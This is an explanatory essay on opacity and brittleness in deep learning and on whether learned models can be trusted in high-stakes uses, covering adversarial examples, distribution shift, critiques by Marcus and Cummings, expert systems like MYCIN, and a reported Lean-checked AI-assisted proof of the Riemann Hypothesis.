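# Opacity and brittleness in deep learning, and whether learned models can be trusted with high-stakes decisions

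## What opacity and brittleness mean

Deep learning builds computer programs by having a large mathematical function, called a neural network, learn its behaviour from examples. Most current systems for reading medical images, recognising speech, writing text and steering driverless cars rely on it. Critics complain that the resulting models are opaque, meaning that people cannot tell why a model gives the outputs it does, and brittle, meaning that a model which works well fails when conditions change slightly. Many critics conclude that such models should not make decisions, or run machines, where a mistake can deprive someone of life or liberty. Researchers who defend learned models reply that thorough testing can justify trust in a system nobody can interpret, or that a simpler component can override it when it goes wrong. Both sides use "opaque" and "brittle" for several different conditions,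 and some of the disagreement disappears once they specify which condition they mean.

### How a network gets its rules

To build a network that names the animal in a photograph, engineers first fix its architecture, which is the number of simple units (neurons) and the way the layers of neurons connect. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable factors called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function σ, so its output is σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …). The weights start out as random numbers, so the network's first answers are worthless. The engineers then train it on a large collection of photographs x with their correct labels y. A loss function measures how far the network's answer f(x) is from the label. A common choice is the squared difference, (y − f(x))² (Stein and Raidl, 2026, *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*). For each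 small batch of examples, gradient descent calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss, then moves every weight a little in that direction. Finally, the engineers test the network on examples they held back from training, and if it scores well they usually put it to use.

Nobody writes a rule about stripes or whiskers. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains that developers design the rules of training, but the specific behaviour emerges as billions of weights are adjusted. The developers end up with a very long list of unexplained numbers and a score on held-back examples, which normally come from the same collection as the training examples. The complaint about opacity starts from the unexplained numbers, and the complaint about brittleness starts from the score, because it covers only conditions like those in the collection.

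### Kinds of opacity

An influential definition of opacity comes from the philosophy of computer simulation and predates the current dispute. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2008) calls a process opaque to a person X at a time t if X does not know at t all of its "epistemically relevant" elements, roughly those that bear on whether its result deserves belief. A model can therefore be more opaque to a patient than to its developer, and can become less opaque after a few years of research. Humphreys also defines a stronger notion, in which a process is *essentially* opaque to X if X could never know all the relevant elements, given the kind of being X is. Humphreys argues that most scientific simulations are essentially opaque to humans because they run through far more steps than any person or group could examine.

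The weak point is the phrase "relevant elements", which Beisbart (2021) challenges in *Opacity thought through*. A scientist can know all the steps of a climate simulation if the steps are large, such as the computed state of the climate at each date, because these appear in the output. If the steps are single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant, so neither way of dividing the simulation shows that it is opaque. Beisbart instead calls a method opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This definition lets one compare two methods. It is also close to what critics of deep learning mean, which is that informed people cannot say why a model produces the outputs it does.

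The word "informed" excludes some cases that people also call black boxes. Burrell (2016) distinguished three sources of opacity, which *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) lists as corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and scale and complexity. They require different remedies. A court can order a company to disclose its model, and a course in statistics can help a judge to read it, but neither helps when a model is too large for its own designers to follow. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, is a black box because it is proprietary; its documentation indicates that it is not too complex to understand. Objections to its secrecy therefore do not apply to deep learning as such. *Deep opacity and AI* (Müller, 2025) instead classifies opacity by who lacks the knowledge. In "shallow" opacity the people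 whom a system affects do not know what it does, in "standard black box" opacity the analysts do not know either, and in "deep" opacity the analysts could not possibly know what it might do.

Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, distinguishes two kinds of opacity that can remain even when experts can inspect every weight. A network is *inference-opaque* when they cannot say, in general, why a given input leads to a given output, and *training-opaque* when they cannot say how the training data led to these particular weights. A doctor can justify a cancer diagnosis with either kind of explanation, by pointing to a patch on the scan that looks like a tumour or by saying that the patient's symptoms are the same as those of earlier patients who had cancer.

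Søgaard then asks which features of neural networks are enough to produce each kind of opacity. The test is to add the feature to a model that everybody finds easy to read, such as a small decision tree (a nest of if-then-else questions), and see whether the model stays readable. A tree with a few non-linear rules stays readable, but one with a million nested conditions does not, even though each line is plain English. Size alone is therefore enough to produce inference-opacity, and Søgaard knows of no small model that has it.

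Training-opacity, unlike inference-opacity, comes from training on small batches whose order affects the result. A toy network with two weights is easy to read but still training-opaque, because perhaps millions of examples have changed each weight in an order that nobody recorded. A thought experiment shows that the two kinds of opacity are independent. By extraordinary luck, one network's random starting weights could equal the final weights of a fully trained network. The two networks would be equally hard to read, so a network's history makes no difference to its inference-opacity.

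Stein and Raidl's term *learning opacity* covers more than the link from data to weights. It includes any failure to understand how the weights evolve during training, including well-known surprises such as grokking, in which a network starts to succeed on new examples long after it has mastered its training examples. They attribute this opacity to training's sensitivity to its random starting point and its data, and to feedback, since each adjustment depends on the weights produced by earlier ones. They suspect that some opacity is irreducible, because removing these properties would fundamentally change how networks learn. Most disputes about high-stakes use concern inference-opacity, because a patient or a defendant wants the reason for a particular output. Training-opacity is more of a problem for an engineer who has found a fault and has to decide which data to add or remove.

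### Brittleness and its opposite

In *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, Cummings (2021) calls an algorithm brittle when it cannot adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions. Her example is a speech system that understands a sentence from a New Yorker but not the same sentence from someone in Appalachia. This conveys the idea, but every model and every person fails under *some* change of conditions, so a definition must specify which changes count before it can apply to a particular system.

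Philosophers of machine learning have defined brittleness through its opposite, robustness, which they treat as a relation with four parts. The target is what should stay stable, the modifier is what varies, the domain is the range over which the modifier may vary, and the tolerance is how much change in the target one will accept. If T is the target in its normal state and T(m) is its value when the modifier is set to m, then the target is robust if the distance between T and T(m) is no greater than the tolerance for *every* m in the domain.

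Suppose a model reads chest X-rays correctly 94% of the time, and a hospital group that owns five makes of X-ray machine will tolerate a drop of two percentage points. The target is the share of correct readings, the modifier is the make of machine, and the domain is the list of five makes. If the model scores 93% on four makes and 80% on the fifth, it is not robust over that domain, even if the hospitals rarely use the fifth. Without the fifth make on the list, the same model is robust. A claim that a model is robust or brittle is therefore incomplete unless it states the domain and the tolerance.

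Regulatory definitions of robustness do not always specify the conditions under which a model must perform. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a study of how to assess robustness under the European Union's AI Act, cites an existing technical standard that defines a neural network's robustness as its ability to maintain its performance under any circumstances. No model could meet that definition, because every model performs worse under some conditions. Reliability engineers are stricter about what a claim must include. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a claim of reliability is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a specified range of operating conditions, and documented evidence.

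In everyday use, "brittle" means more than "not robust" in two ways. First, a brittle system fails abruptly. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) contrasts abrupt failure with graceful degradation when conditions depart from normal. It treats this separately from consistency, which is whether a system behaves the same way when run several times under identical conditions. A model that loses a little accuracy as fog thickens degrades gracefully. Second, a brittle system fails because of a change that should not matter, or that a competent person would cope with. Failure on an image too dark for any radiologist to read is therefore not a sign of brittleness. A model that performs badly everywhere is not brittle either.

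### Attack, shift and shortcut

People can make a model fail on purpose. In an experiment that Cummings describes, researchers put four black and white stickers on a stop sign, and a computer vision algorithm read it as a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign. An adversarial example is an input like this one, altered slightly and on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. Such inputs rarely arise by chance, but that is little reassurance because the people who make them are looking for the worst case.

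Much more often, a model fails without anyone intending it, as when snow covers part of the lane markings or a caller has an accent that was rare in the training recordings. This is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) separates several forms. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for each input does not, as with the accent. In label shift, the mix of answers changes while each kind of case looks the same as before, for instance when a screening program moves from a specialist hospital, where many patients are ill, to the general public, where few are. In concept drift, the relation between inputs and correct answers changes. For example, loss of smell was a strong sign of COVID-19 in 2020 but a much weaker one by late 2022, after the virus had mutated. Experienced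 doctors had to relearn that too, so a model's errors under concept drift are not always brittleness in the full sense. Sometimes the model's own use causes the shift, as when loan applicants make small transactions to raise their credit scores.

A shortcut, by contrast, is a fault in the model that exists before anything in the world changes. The model relies on a feature that happens to accompany the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to it. One model for diagnosing pneumonia from X-rays owed part of its accuracy to incidental details such as hooks at the edges of the images. It scored well on held-back images because they had the same details. A shift, such as a move to a hospital whose images lack those details, exposes the shortcut. People take shortcuts too. Søgaard imagines a doctor, Mary, whose sleep apnea patients have all, by coincidence, had bushy eyebrows,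 and who diagnoses the next patient with bushy eyebrows with sleep apnea. Mary may be unable to say whether the eyebrows influenced her.

### High stakes, advice and control

The speech system that fails on an accent is a nuisance when it answers the phone for a bank, but Cummings points out that the same kind of failure can kill when the software is looking for pedestrians or tumours. The technology may be identical in both cases, but the stakes depend on how much harm a single error can do and how hard it is to undo. That harm includes loss of liberty as well as loss of life, which is why a program like COMPAS comes up in the same debates as driverless cars. European law follows a similar idea. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025) explains that the law of that name regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose, already applies in part, and will take full effect in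 2028. Higher stakes also shrink the tolerance in the definition of robustness, so a drop in accuracy that nobody would notice in a spam filter may be unacceptable in a tool that supports diagnosis.

In high-stakes uses, a model can advise a person or control a physical system directly. A decision aid gives a score or a recommendation to someone, such as a radiologist or a judge, who can ask for reasons, look at other evidence and overrule it. A learned controller sets the actions of a physical system, such as steering or braking, many times a second. There may be no time for anyone to read an explanation of these actions as they happen, though engineers can still use one before the system goes into service or after an accident. A controller's actions also change what its sensors pick up next, so a small steering error can carry a car into a position unlike anything in the training data.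 But a simpler device can measure and check some of what a controller must avoid, such as coming too close to the car in front. Such a check is much harder to build for a prediction that somebody will commit a crime.

A controller does not become an aid just because a human is present. Cummings discusses fatal crashes of Tesla cars on Autopilot, a driving assistance feature, in which the system failed to detect objects directly ahead. The drivers were supposed to be supervising, but they were inattentive and did not realise that the car still needed their judgement, so in practice the software was driving.

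### Three forms of one question

Whether opacity and brittleness are separate problems can be divided into three questions. The first is whether either property can logically occur without the other. The definitions suggest that it can, since opacity concerns how well people understand a model and brittleness concerns how the model performs when conditions change. For example, the rule "if there is a hook at the edge of the image, report pneumonia" is easy to understand, but it would fail at a hospital where the hook had no connection to pneumonia.

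Opacity and brittleness are distinct by definition, but they may have a common cause in the networks people build. One candidate is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. If superposition makes a network both hard to interpret and easy to fool, then work on one problem may help with the other.

For someone who has to approve a particular system, the most pressing question is whether they can judge how brittle a model is without understanding how it works. Doboszewski and Elder argue that, in the right setting, one can establish the reliability of an opaque method without opening the black box, as scientists have long done with instruments. In black hole imaging, they would trust such methods only where other methods provide an independent check on the results. But testers can only vary the conditions they think of, and may miss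 others that cause failures. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, quoted in Computer Weekly, warns that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict how useful or risky a general-purpose model will be in the real world. People also disagree about what counts as failure. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* treats a correct answer that follows from invalid reasoning as a failure of reasoning, and by that standard an evaluator who looks only at answers will miss some failures.

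Answering one form of the question does not settle the others. For example, opacity and brittleness could be distinct properties with distinct causes, yet it might still be impossible to rule out brittleness in a particular model, for a particular use, without knowing something about what happens inside it.

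## The critics' case against learned models in high-stakes use

Critics of deep learning usually complain of both opacity and brittleness, but the best-known critics rely mainly on brittleness. *Deep Learning* (Marcus, 2018) raises ten objections to the technique, and only one concerns opacity. Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, thought it unclear how much opacity would matter in the long run. It might not matter if a system was robust and self-contained enough, but it could matter a great deal if engineers wanted to build a network into a larger system, because they would have to find the network's faults. Doctors and traders might also want to know how a network had reached a decision.

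### Marcus's objections of 2018

Marcus traced many of the other objections to one weakness. Networks handle new cases close to their training examples much better than cases beyond them. In 1997 he had trained small networks to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers as examples. The networks copied some even numbers they had not seen but failed on every odd number, answering 14 (1110), for instance, when the input was 15 (1111). Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so training had never required the last output unit to switch on. This is a clear case of brittleness, since a person would copy 15 without difficulty, but it does not depend on opacity because the reason for the failure is easy to see.

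Larger networks failed in similar ways. Robin Jia and Percy Liang tested sixteen models that answered questions about a passage of text. Inserting distracting sentences into the passages cut the models' average accuracy from 75% to 36%. Researchers at the company Vicarious found that a program trained to play the video game Breakout failed when they moved the paddle to a different height. Marcus concluded that such programs had no concept of a paddle or a wall and had learned only what to do in a narrow set of circumstances.

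The last of the ten objections, that deep learning is hard to engineer with, rests on both opacity and brittleness. Marcus cited the researcher Léon Bottou, who pointed out that aircraft designers build an engine from simpler parts with guaranteed performance, but machine learning offers no comparable guarantees. Peter Norvig of Google had also said that learned programs lack the transparency that helps programmers debug ordinary ones.

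Some of Marcus's 2018 objections are now only of historical interest. He knew of nobody who had tried to make deep learning answer questions such as whether one can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, but chatbots now answer them easily. His objection about guarantees is still relevant, because a network can become much more capable without anyone being able to guarantee what it will do.

### Six limits and a proposed remedy

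Eight years later, *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) lists six limits. Three concern what networks can learn: they reason poorly about structure and cause, need a great deal of data, and do not easily absorb expert knowledge. The other three concern explainability, guarantees and distribution drift. The paper lists these as separate faults, and they bear directly on high-stakes use.

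The explainability criticism is that learned models are opaque. Belle and Marcus cite Cynthia Rudin, who argues that high-stakes decisions call for readable models. The safety engineers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby also start from opacity, arguing that nobody can justify trusting a critical component without understanding its behaviour almost completely.

Distribution drift is another name for distribution shift, so this is the charge of brittleness. Belle and Marcus extend it to almost every statistical model that learns from data, because nothing in such a model prepares it for conditions unlike those that produced the data. A formula with three variables has the same weakness, so on their account replacing an opaque model with a readable one would not be enough to prevent brittleness.

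Critics also complain that learned models lack guarantees, which is not quite the same as being opaque or brittle. A network spreads probability over its possible outputs, and some of it may go to outputs that nobody should ever allow, such as a fatal dose of a drug. This can happen under familiar conditions, and in a model that people understand. The model lacks assurance, meaning a justified claim that its failures will stay below a stated rate. Carchidi (2026), in *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, quotes a report in which the US National Academies call it "essentially impossible" for statistical learning alone to close the gap between 95% safety (one failure in 20) and 99.99999999% (one in 10 billion).

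Belle and Marcus propose neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic AI, the older approach in which people write down knowledge as explicit rules and a program draws conclusions from them. A person can follow a rule-based program's reasoning, and the program can guarantee correct answers within its field. But it handles raw images and sound poorly. Even a black-and-white image of 16 by 16 pixels can take 2²⁵⁶ different forms, far too many to cover with rules. Rule-based programs are also brittle in situations their programmers did not foresee. Carchidi recalls that in 1984, critics of an American military programme built on such software warned that it would act inappropriately when something unanticipated happened, which is also a criticism people now make of neural networks.

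Engineers can combine networks and rules in several ways, which give very different amounts of protection. One is to write a rule into the training. Suppose a network reads traffic lights and gives a separate probability for each colour, and the engineers know that red and green are never on together. They can add a penalty to the loss function:

total loss = prediction error + λ × (−ln p)

Here p is the probability that the network's answer obeys the rule, and λ sets how much the rule counts. If the network gives red a probability of 0.9 and green 0.5, and the two are treated as independent, the forbidden combination has a probability of 0.45. So p is 0.55, and −ln p is about 0.6. As p approaches 1, the penalty approaches 0.

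The penalty only discourages violations on the training examples, and Belle and Marcus admit that a network may violate the rule after training. They also cite evidence that a network can learn something other than what its designers intended. For example, a hospital might have a rule to refer any patient with fluid or a tumour in the lung. A network could satisfy this rule perfectly while using a single internal signal for both conditions. If the hospital then added a rule for draining fluid, the system would also recommend draining tumours.

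In another design, the network translates a problem into symbols and a separate program does the reasoning. When someone asks ChatGPT for the distance from Chicago to Tokyo, an extension can turn the question into a query for Wolfram Alpha, a program that looks up the answer. But the network may still mistranslate the question. Similarly, a car with a perfect set of traffic rules would apply the wrong one if its network mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign.

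Where the translation is right, the separate program can guarantee that its answer is correct, which a network's score cannot do. Carchidi describes tests in which researchers at Arizona State University gave puzzles about stacking blocks to o1-preview, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024. It solved 97.8% of the standard puzzles, but only 23.63% of those that needed at least 20 steps. Fast Downward, a symbolic planning program, solved them all. The best models are now far ahead of o1-preview, so its scores are a poor guide to what they can do. But Fast Downward's advantage does not depend on those scores, because its method guarantees that the plans it returns are correct.

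The strongest protection is a program that checks the model's output. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that Belle and Marcus count as neuro-symbolic, uses a language model to suggest steps in a mathematical proof. The software that runs Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, then accepts or rejects them. It rejects invalid proofs however opaque or erratic the language model is.

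Belle and Marcus consider combining neural and symbolic methods probably necessary for trustworthiness, but not sufficient. They say it is no "magic bullet" and accept that formal methods may miss harms nobody can quantify. Their definition of neuro-symbolic is so broad that their claim that it is necessary is hard to test. It includes language models that run ordinary computer code, so most of the leading chatbots already qualify.

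### Cummings on uncertainty

Mary Cummings is a former US Navy fighter pilot who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University. Her 2025 paper, *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, draws on the history of drones and driverless cars. It calls for a ban on using generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or sound, to control or guide any weapon. The ban would last until engineers can predict the model's hallucinations, or made-up outputs. Cummings would also keep generative AI out of other safety-critical systems.

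Cummings ranks tasks by how much uncertainty they involve. The lowest level is skill, such as keeping a drone balanced in flight, and the next is following rules, such as staying inside a permitted area. Existing automation does both well. The third level is knowledge-based reasoning, which a machine needs when no stored rule fits the situation. In 2023, for example, a Russian jet dumped fuel on an American MQ-9 drone and damaged its propeller. The drone had no rule for this, and its remote operators could not react in time. The highest level is expertise, which American forces needed during the 1991 Gulf War to decide whether a plant labelled in English as a baby milk factory was making biological weapons. They bombed it, and people still argue about whether they were right.

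In a second paper, *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, Cummings (2026) explains why she thinks neural networks cannot work at the upper levels. They match patterns, which approximates reasoning but generalises badly when the situation is uncertain. For example, self-driving cars have stayed still while a large truck reversed towards them to make a tight turn, and been hit. A human driver would have backed up to make room. Many people want AI for these uncertain situations, but Cummings argues that a model that hallucinates only adds to the uncertainty.

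This argument rests on brittleness, and contrasting pattern matching with reasoning adds little to it. Testers can check whether a car makes room for a reversing truck without deciding whether the car reasons. Cummings herself notes that researchers have no common definition of reasoning in generative AI, and Carchidi, who builds on her work, avoids the word as a distraction.

Cummings's condition for lifting the ban is that engineers know which circumstances make hallucinations more likely. She does not ask them to explain every output. If shadows in tunnels made a car detect obstacles that were not there, for example, brighter headlights might solve the problem. Engineers could identify such circumstances even if most of the network remained opaque to them.

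### A chart of risk

Both papers chart AI systems by two properties. The vertical axis is safety-criticality, or how likely a malfunction is to kill or seriously injure someone. The horizontal axis is non-determinism, or how likely the system is to give different answers to the same input. A robot vacuum cleaner is low on the chart however randomly it moves, and so is video game software that tracks a player's body, because it is unpredictable but harmless. Driverless cars and autonomous aircraft are near the top right, and generative AI in weapons is above them. Cummings rates the risk as negligible in the lower half, moderate in the upper left and significant in the upper right.

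The horizontal axis is a poor measure of danger if taken literally. A trained network gives the same output whenever it runs with the same weights and the same input, apart from small rounding differences between computers. Cummings writes instead that a neural network gives a different output every time it runs, even on the same input, and in an interview for Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026) she called networks "nondeterministic by design". Chatbots vary their answers because their designers add a random choice among likely next words, which they can switch off.

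Consistency also doesn't make a system safe. The algorithm that mistook a stop sign with stickers for a speed limit sign would be just as dangerous if it made the same mistake every time. Cummings suggests that numerical estimates of uncertainty could replace the chart's horizontal axis, which would make more sense. A system in the top right corner would then be one that can kill people and that fails unpredictably.

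### A ban or better tests

The two papers seem to disagree about what governments should do. Cummings wants a moratorium in the first, but in the second she prefers rigorous testing and governance to outright bans, because weapons and smart home devices use the same AI technology and because countries can decline to join a ban, as some have with the Ottawa Convention on landmines. The papers differ partly in scope, since the moratorium covers generative AI and the second paper covers all AI in weapons, including computer vision. But the second paper does not repeat the call to prohibit generative AI, though it still describes it as highly unsuitable for weapons. Cummings was still strongly opposed in September 2026, when she told Physics Today that there had "never been a worse idea" than letting large language models control weapons. She was as firmly against putting them in nuclear reactors.

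Both papers call for physical test ranges. Cummings points out that the American military developed drones for 30 years before deploying them in 1995, whereas generative AI went from a founding paper in 2014 to a commercial product in 2020 with no military development. This complaint is about missing evidence, so it would apply equally to a transparent and robust system that nobody had tested.

Cummings also raises a serious objection to her own ban, which is that engineers discover how these systems fail by using them in the real world. Companies learned how often self-driving cars would brake for nonexistent obstacles only after the cars were on the road. She doubts that simulation alone could ever make generative AI fit for use in weapons. She instead proposes test ranges, which expose a system to real conditions without putting the public at risk.

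### Evidence that has aged

Much of Cummings's evidence about generative AI comes from studies of GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. In those studies, GPT-4 planned successfully in roughly 12% of attempts without significant human help. It succeeded at route planning 10.3% of the time, or 14.7% when researchers got it to visualise the grid. Cummings's later paper gives 53% as GPT-4's best accuracy in spatial reasoning, but her earlier paper attributes that figure to image generators such as DALL-E. She relied on GPT-4 because it was the most recent language model with many published studies of its reasoning, and she does not count preprints as published. Excluding preprints screens out some weak research, but it also makes her evidence years older than the models that armies and companies are thinking of using.

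Cummings's claim about mathematics is now out of date. In February 2026 she called it well established that generative AI cannot reliably complete mathematical problems. In July Fortune (2026) reported that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works on Lean, thought AI could not yet produce a delicate 150-page proof. Such a proof takes hundreds of steps, and language models tend to cover gaps with plausible-sounding filler. *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in August the company's model Claude tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture from 1859, but made progress on a related problem. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. He published it in Lean instead of English, and it ran to 17 million lines (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic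 mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

Nobody had to trust Claude to accept the proof. Lean's kernel, which checks proofs, confirms that each step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps, so it would have rejected plausible-sounding filler. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day because the formal statement of the hypothesis was correct, the code compiled, it proved exactly that statement, and several independent checkers accepted it. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (MIT, 2026) recorded that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. Two kernels that other programmers had written independently also accepted the whole proof, so a bug in Lean's own kernel could not have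 let an error through unnoticed.

### What the proof settles

The AI proof reported in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) refutes the claim that generative AI cannot do serious mathematics. It also counts against the view that matching patterns can never produce a long chain of valid reasoning. The paper's survey of reactions includes a blog post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that makes this point in its title, "The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis". Critics call language models "stochastic parrots" to imply that they only recombine the text they have seen.

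In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, published two days after the release, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that AI had achieved it alone. Alpöge had guided the work for months, and he and Claude had relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that many people had built over years. Marcus added that formal checking is straightforward in mathematics but difficult elsewhere, and that current AI is still not trustworthy enough for many applications.

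Marcus has a good case that the proof supports the neuro-symbolic proposal, since an external checker is the kind of component that he and Belle recommend. But Lean could only accept or reject what Claude and Alpöge gave it, so the result is also evidence that networks can do far more than critics expected.

The proof is much weaker evidence about reliability. With a checker, a mathematician can discard any number of failed attempts and keep the one that works, losing only time and money. If a self-driving car hits someone, the harm cannot be undone. A checked proof therefore shows how good a system's best output is, but safety depends on how often the system produces a bad one. The Riemann proof does not refute the complaint that generative AI is unreliable, but critics now need newer evidence for it than GPT-4's scores.

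Mathematicians did not need to understand the proof to accept it. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that it would fill about 60,000 pages as a paper, and that Alpöge's original figure of more than 250,000 was a joke. As Torres notes, the checks establish that the code proves the hypothesis but do not explain the proof. Mathematicians still want to understand it because they hope to learn something from it.

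The mathematicians could do without understanding because "valid proof" has an exact definition that a computer can apply. Some requirements on a learned controller, such as the distance to keep from the car in front, are almost as exact. Other high-stakes decisions have no such definition. Experts had carefully vetted Lean's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, but nobody has written an equally exact statement of what makes a shadow on an X-ray a tumour, or a defendant dangerous. Without one, a hospital or court cannot check a model's answer the way mathematicians checked Claude's.

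## Cases where one property appears without the other

If opacity and brittleness can occur separately in practice as well as by definition, there should be real, or at least fully worked, examples of all four combinations. The table lists these examples and the change that each system does or does not withstand.

| | Brittle | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| **Readable** | A medical program made of written rules, when a case falls outside them; a linear classifier with 10,000 inputs, when every input shifts slightly | A linear classifier with ten inputs, when every input shifts slightly |
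| **Opaque** | An ordinary deep network that reads handwritten digits, when someone alters the image to mislead it | A deep network that votes on noisy copies of a photograph, when the alteration is below a calculated size |

### Expert systems

Expert systems, symbolic AI programs that stored a specialist's knowledge as written rules, were the first AI programs that researchers widely called brittle. One of the best known, MYCIN, advised doctors on meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. Buchanan (1981), in *Research on Expert Systems*, counts 450 rules and 500 to 1,000 separate facts in MYCIN, such as that doctors usually treat streptococcal infections with penicillin. If a patient's data matched the first part of a rule, the program carried out the second part. A doctor could ask why MYCIN needed a piece of information, and it would list the goals it was working towards. Buchanan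 made this transparency one of three defining features of an expert system, along with usefulness and high performance. He noted that statistical pattern recognition programs also performed well, but that people learned little from going through their algebra.

McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, reports that MYCIN scored better than practising physicians and about as well as experts in bacterial diseases. But he also called expert systems "brittle", meaning that they were hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually did not recognise their own limits. If a doctor told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die of cholera long before then, because the diarrhoea needs treatment too. If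 the doctor entered a bacterium that scientists came to understand only after MYCIN was finished, such as the one that causes Legionnaires' disease, the program returned "unrecognized response".

The cholera failure is much more dangerous, because the advice looks like any other advice from MYCIN. Being able to read the rules was little protection, since every rule could be correct and the program would still fail because one was missing. A reader would have had to think of cholera to notice the gap, although the rules made the failure easy to explain once someone had found it. McCarthy also points out that MYCIN could represent bacteria, symptoms and antibiotics but had no concept of illness or death, so it could not account for a patient dying during treatment.

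Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) observed that expert systems often succeeded because of their narrow focus, which helps to explain both MYCIN's high scores and its failures. Researchers disagreed about how to reduce brittleness. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, described it as a general weakness of large software when it meets problems its builders did not foresee. They planned a huge store of everyday knowledge, for example that an object cannot be in two places at once, for programs to use when their specialised rules ran out. John Holland preferred programs that generate and test their own rules. Bull, in *Learning Classifier Systems*, quotes a 1986 book in which Holland and colleagues promised learning without the "brittleness" of most expert systems. Some researchers in the 1980s therefore saw learning as the remedy for brittleness, which critics now attribute to learning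 itself.

### Ten thousand small changes

MYCIN failed on cases outside its scope, but a readable model can also be brittle on cases well within its scope. A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results to get a score, and answers yes if the score is positive and no if it is negative. Suppose that a classifier has 10,000 inputs, that every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and that a particular image has a score of +1. Moving each input by 0.02, down where its weight is positive and up where it is negative, lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002 per input, or 2 in total. The score becomes −1 and the answer changes to no, even though every weight is visible and no input has changed by more than 0.02.

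The change in the score depends heavily on the direction of the moves. If each input moved up or down by 0.02 at random, most of the effects would cancel out. The score would typically change by only about 0.02, so a tester who added random noise of this size would find nothing wrong.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why small changes to the inputs can fool even a linear model. If the model has n inputs and its weights have an average size of m, moving every input by ε in the worst direction changes the score by εmn, so the effect grows with the number of inputs even though each one still moves by only ε. Goodfellow and his colleagues tested this on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s and was wrong on 1.6% of ordinary images. When they moved every pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction, on a scale from 0 to 1, it was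 wrong on 99%. That is a large change, but people can still read the digits because they are almost pure black and white. The model's weights were simple enough to print as a single picture, yet the pattern of changes that fooled it had no obvious connection to the difference between a 3 and a 7.

Each input's contribution to a model with 10,000 weights like this one is a single multiplication that does not depend on the other inputs, and someone who knows the formula can predict the failure from the weights without running a test. Nobody can do that by looking at the weights of a large network. One could still object that the smaller model is not really readable because nobody can take in 10,000 weights, and Søgaard's argument that size alone can make a model opaque partly supports this.

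A linear classifier shows that a model can be brittle without being opaque, but it may not explain why deep networks are brittle. Goodfellow and colleagues thought that deep networks were easy to fool for the same reason as linear classifiers, because they behave almost like linear models. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption and found instead that networks were unusually non-linear in the directions that fooled them.

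### Judging numbers by their colour

Researchers who want a readable model for images often build a concept bottleneck model, in which a neural network translates the image into concepts that people can name and a simpler second stage predicts the answer from them. In *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025) trained several such models to classify handwritten digits as odd or even. The concepts included the digit's number and its colour. All the odd digits were green in the training images, and all the even digits were green in the test images. Every model failed the test, including the researchers' own.

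In the standard models, anyone could see that colour was among the concepts that fed into the answer, although it should not have been. Being able to see this fault did not remove it. The researchers' own model was meant to remove such faults. Their method maps which concepts influence which, then uses a language model to delete the links that make no causal sense. It correctly deleted the link from colour to parity, but the model still failed because the network that translated pixels into concepts had learned the same false pattern.

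The researchers then replaced the network's guess about the number with the true number. This raised their own model's accuracy to about 90%, a bigger improvement than in any of the other models. Supplying the true colour helped none of them. So the readable part of their model was mostly sound, and the failure came largely from the opaque part in front of it. Their model is therefore a less clear-cut example of a readable and brittle model than MYCIN, which had no opaque part, but it is probably closer to what a hospital would be offered as an "interpretable" system for reading scans.

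### A guarantee for an opaque network

Goodfellow and colleagues also pointed out that a linear model cannot keep its output constant near each training example while giving different outputs for different examples. A deep network can in principle, although ordinary training does not produce this behavior. The complexity that makes a deep network hard to interpret therefore also allows it to be robust.

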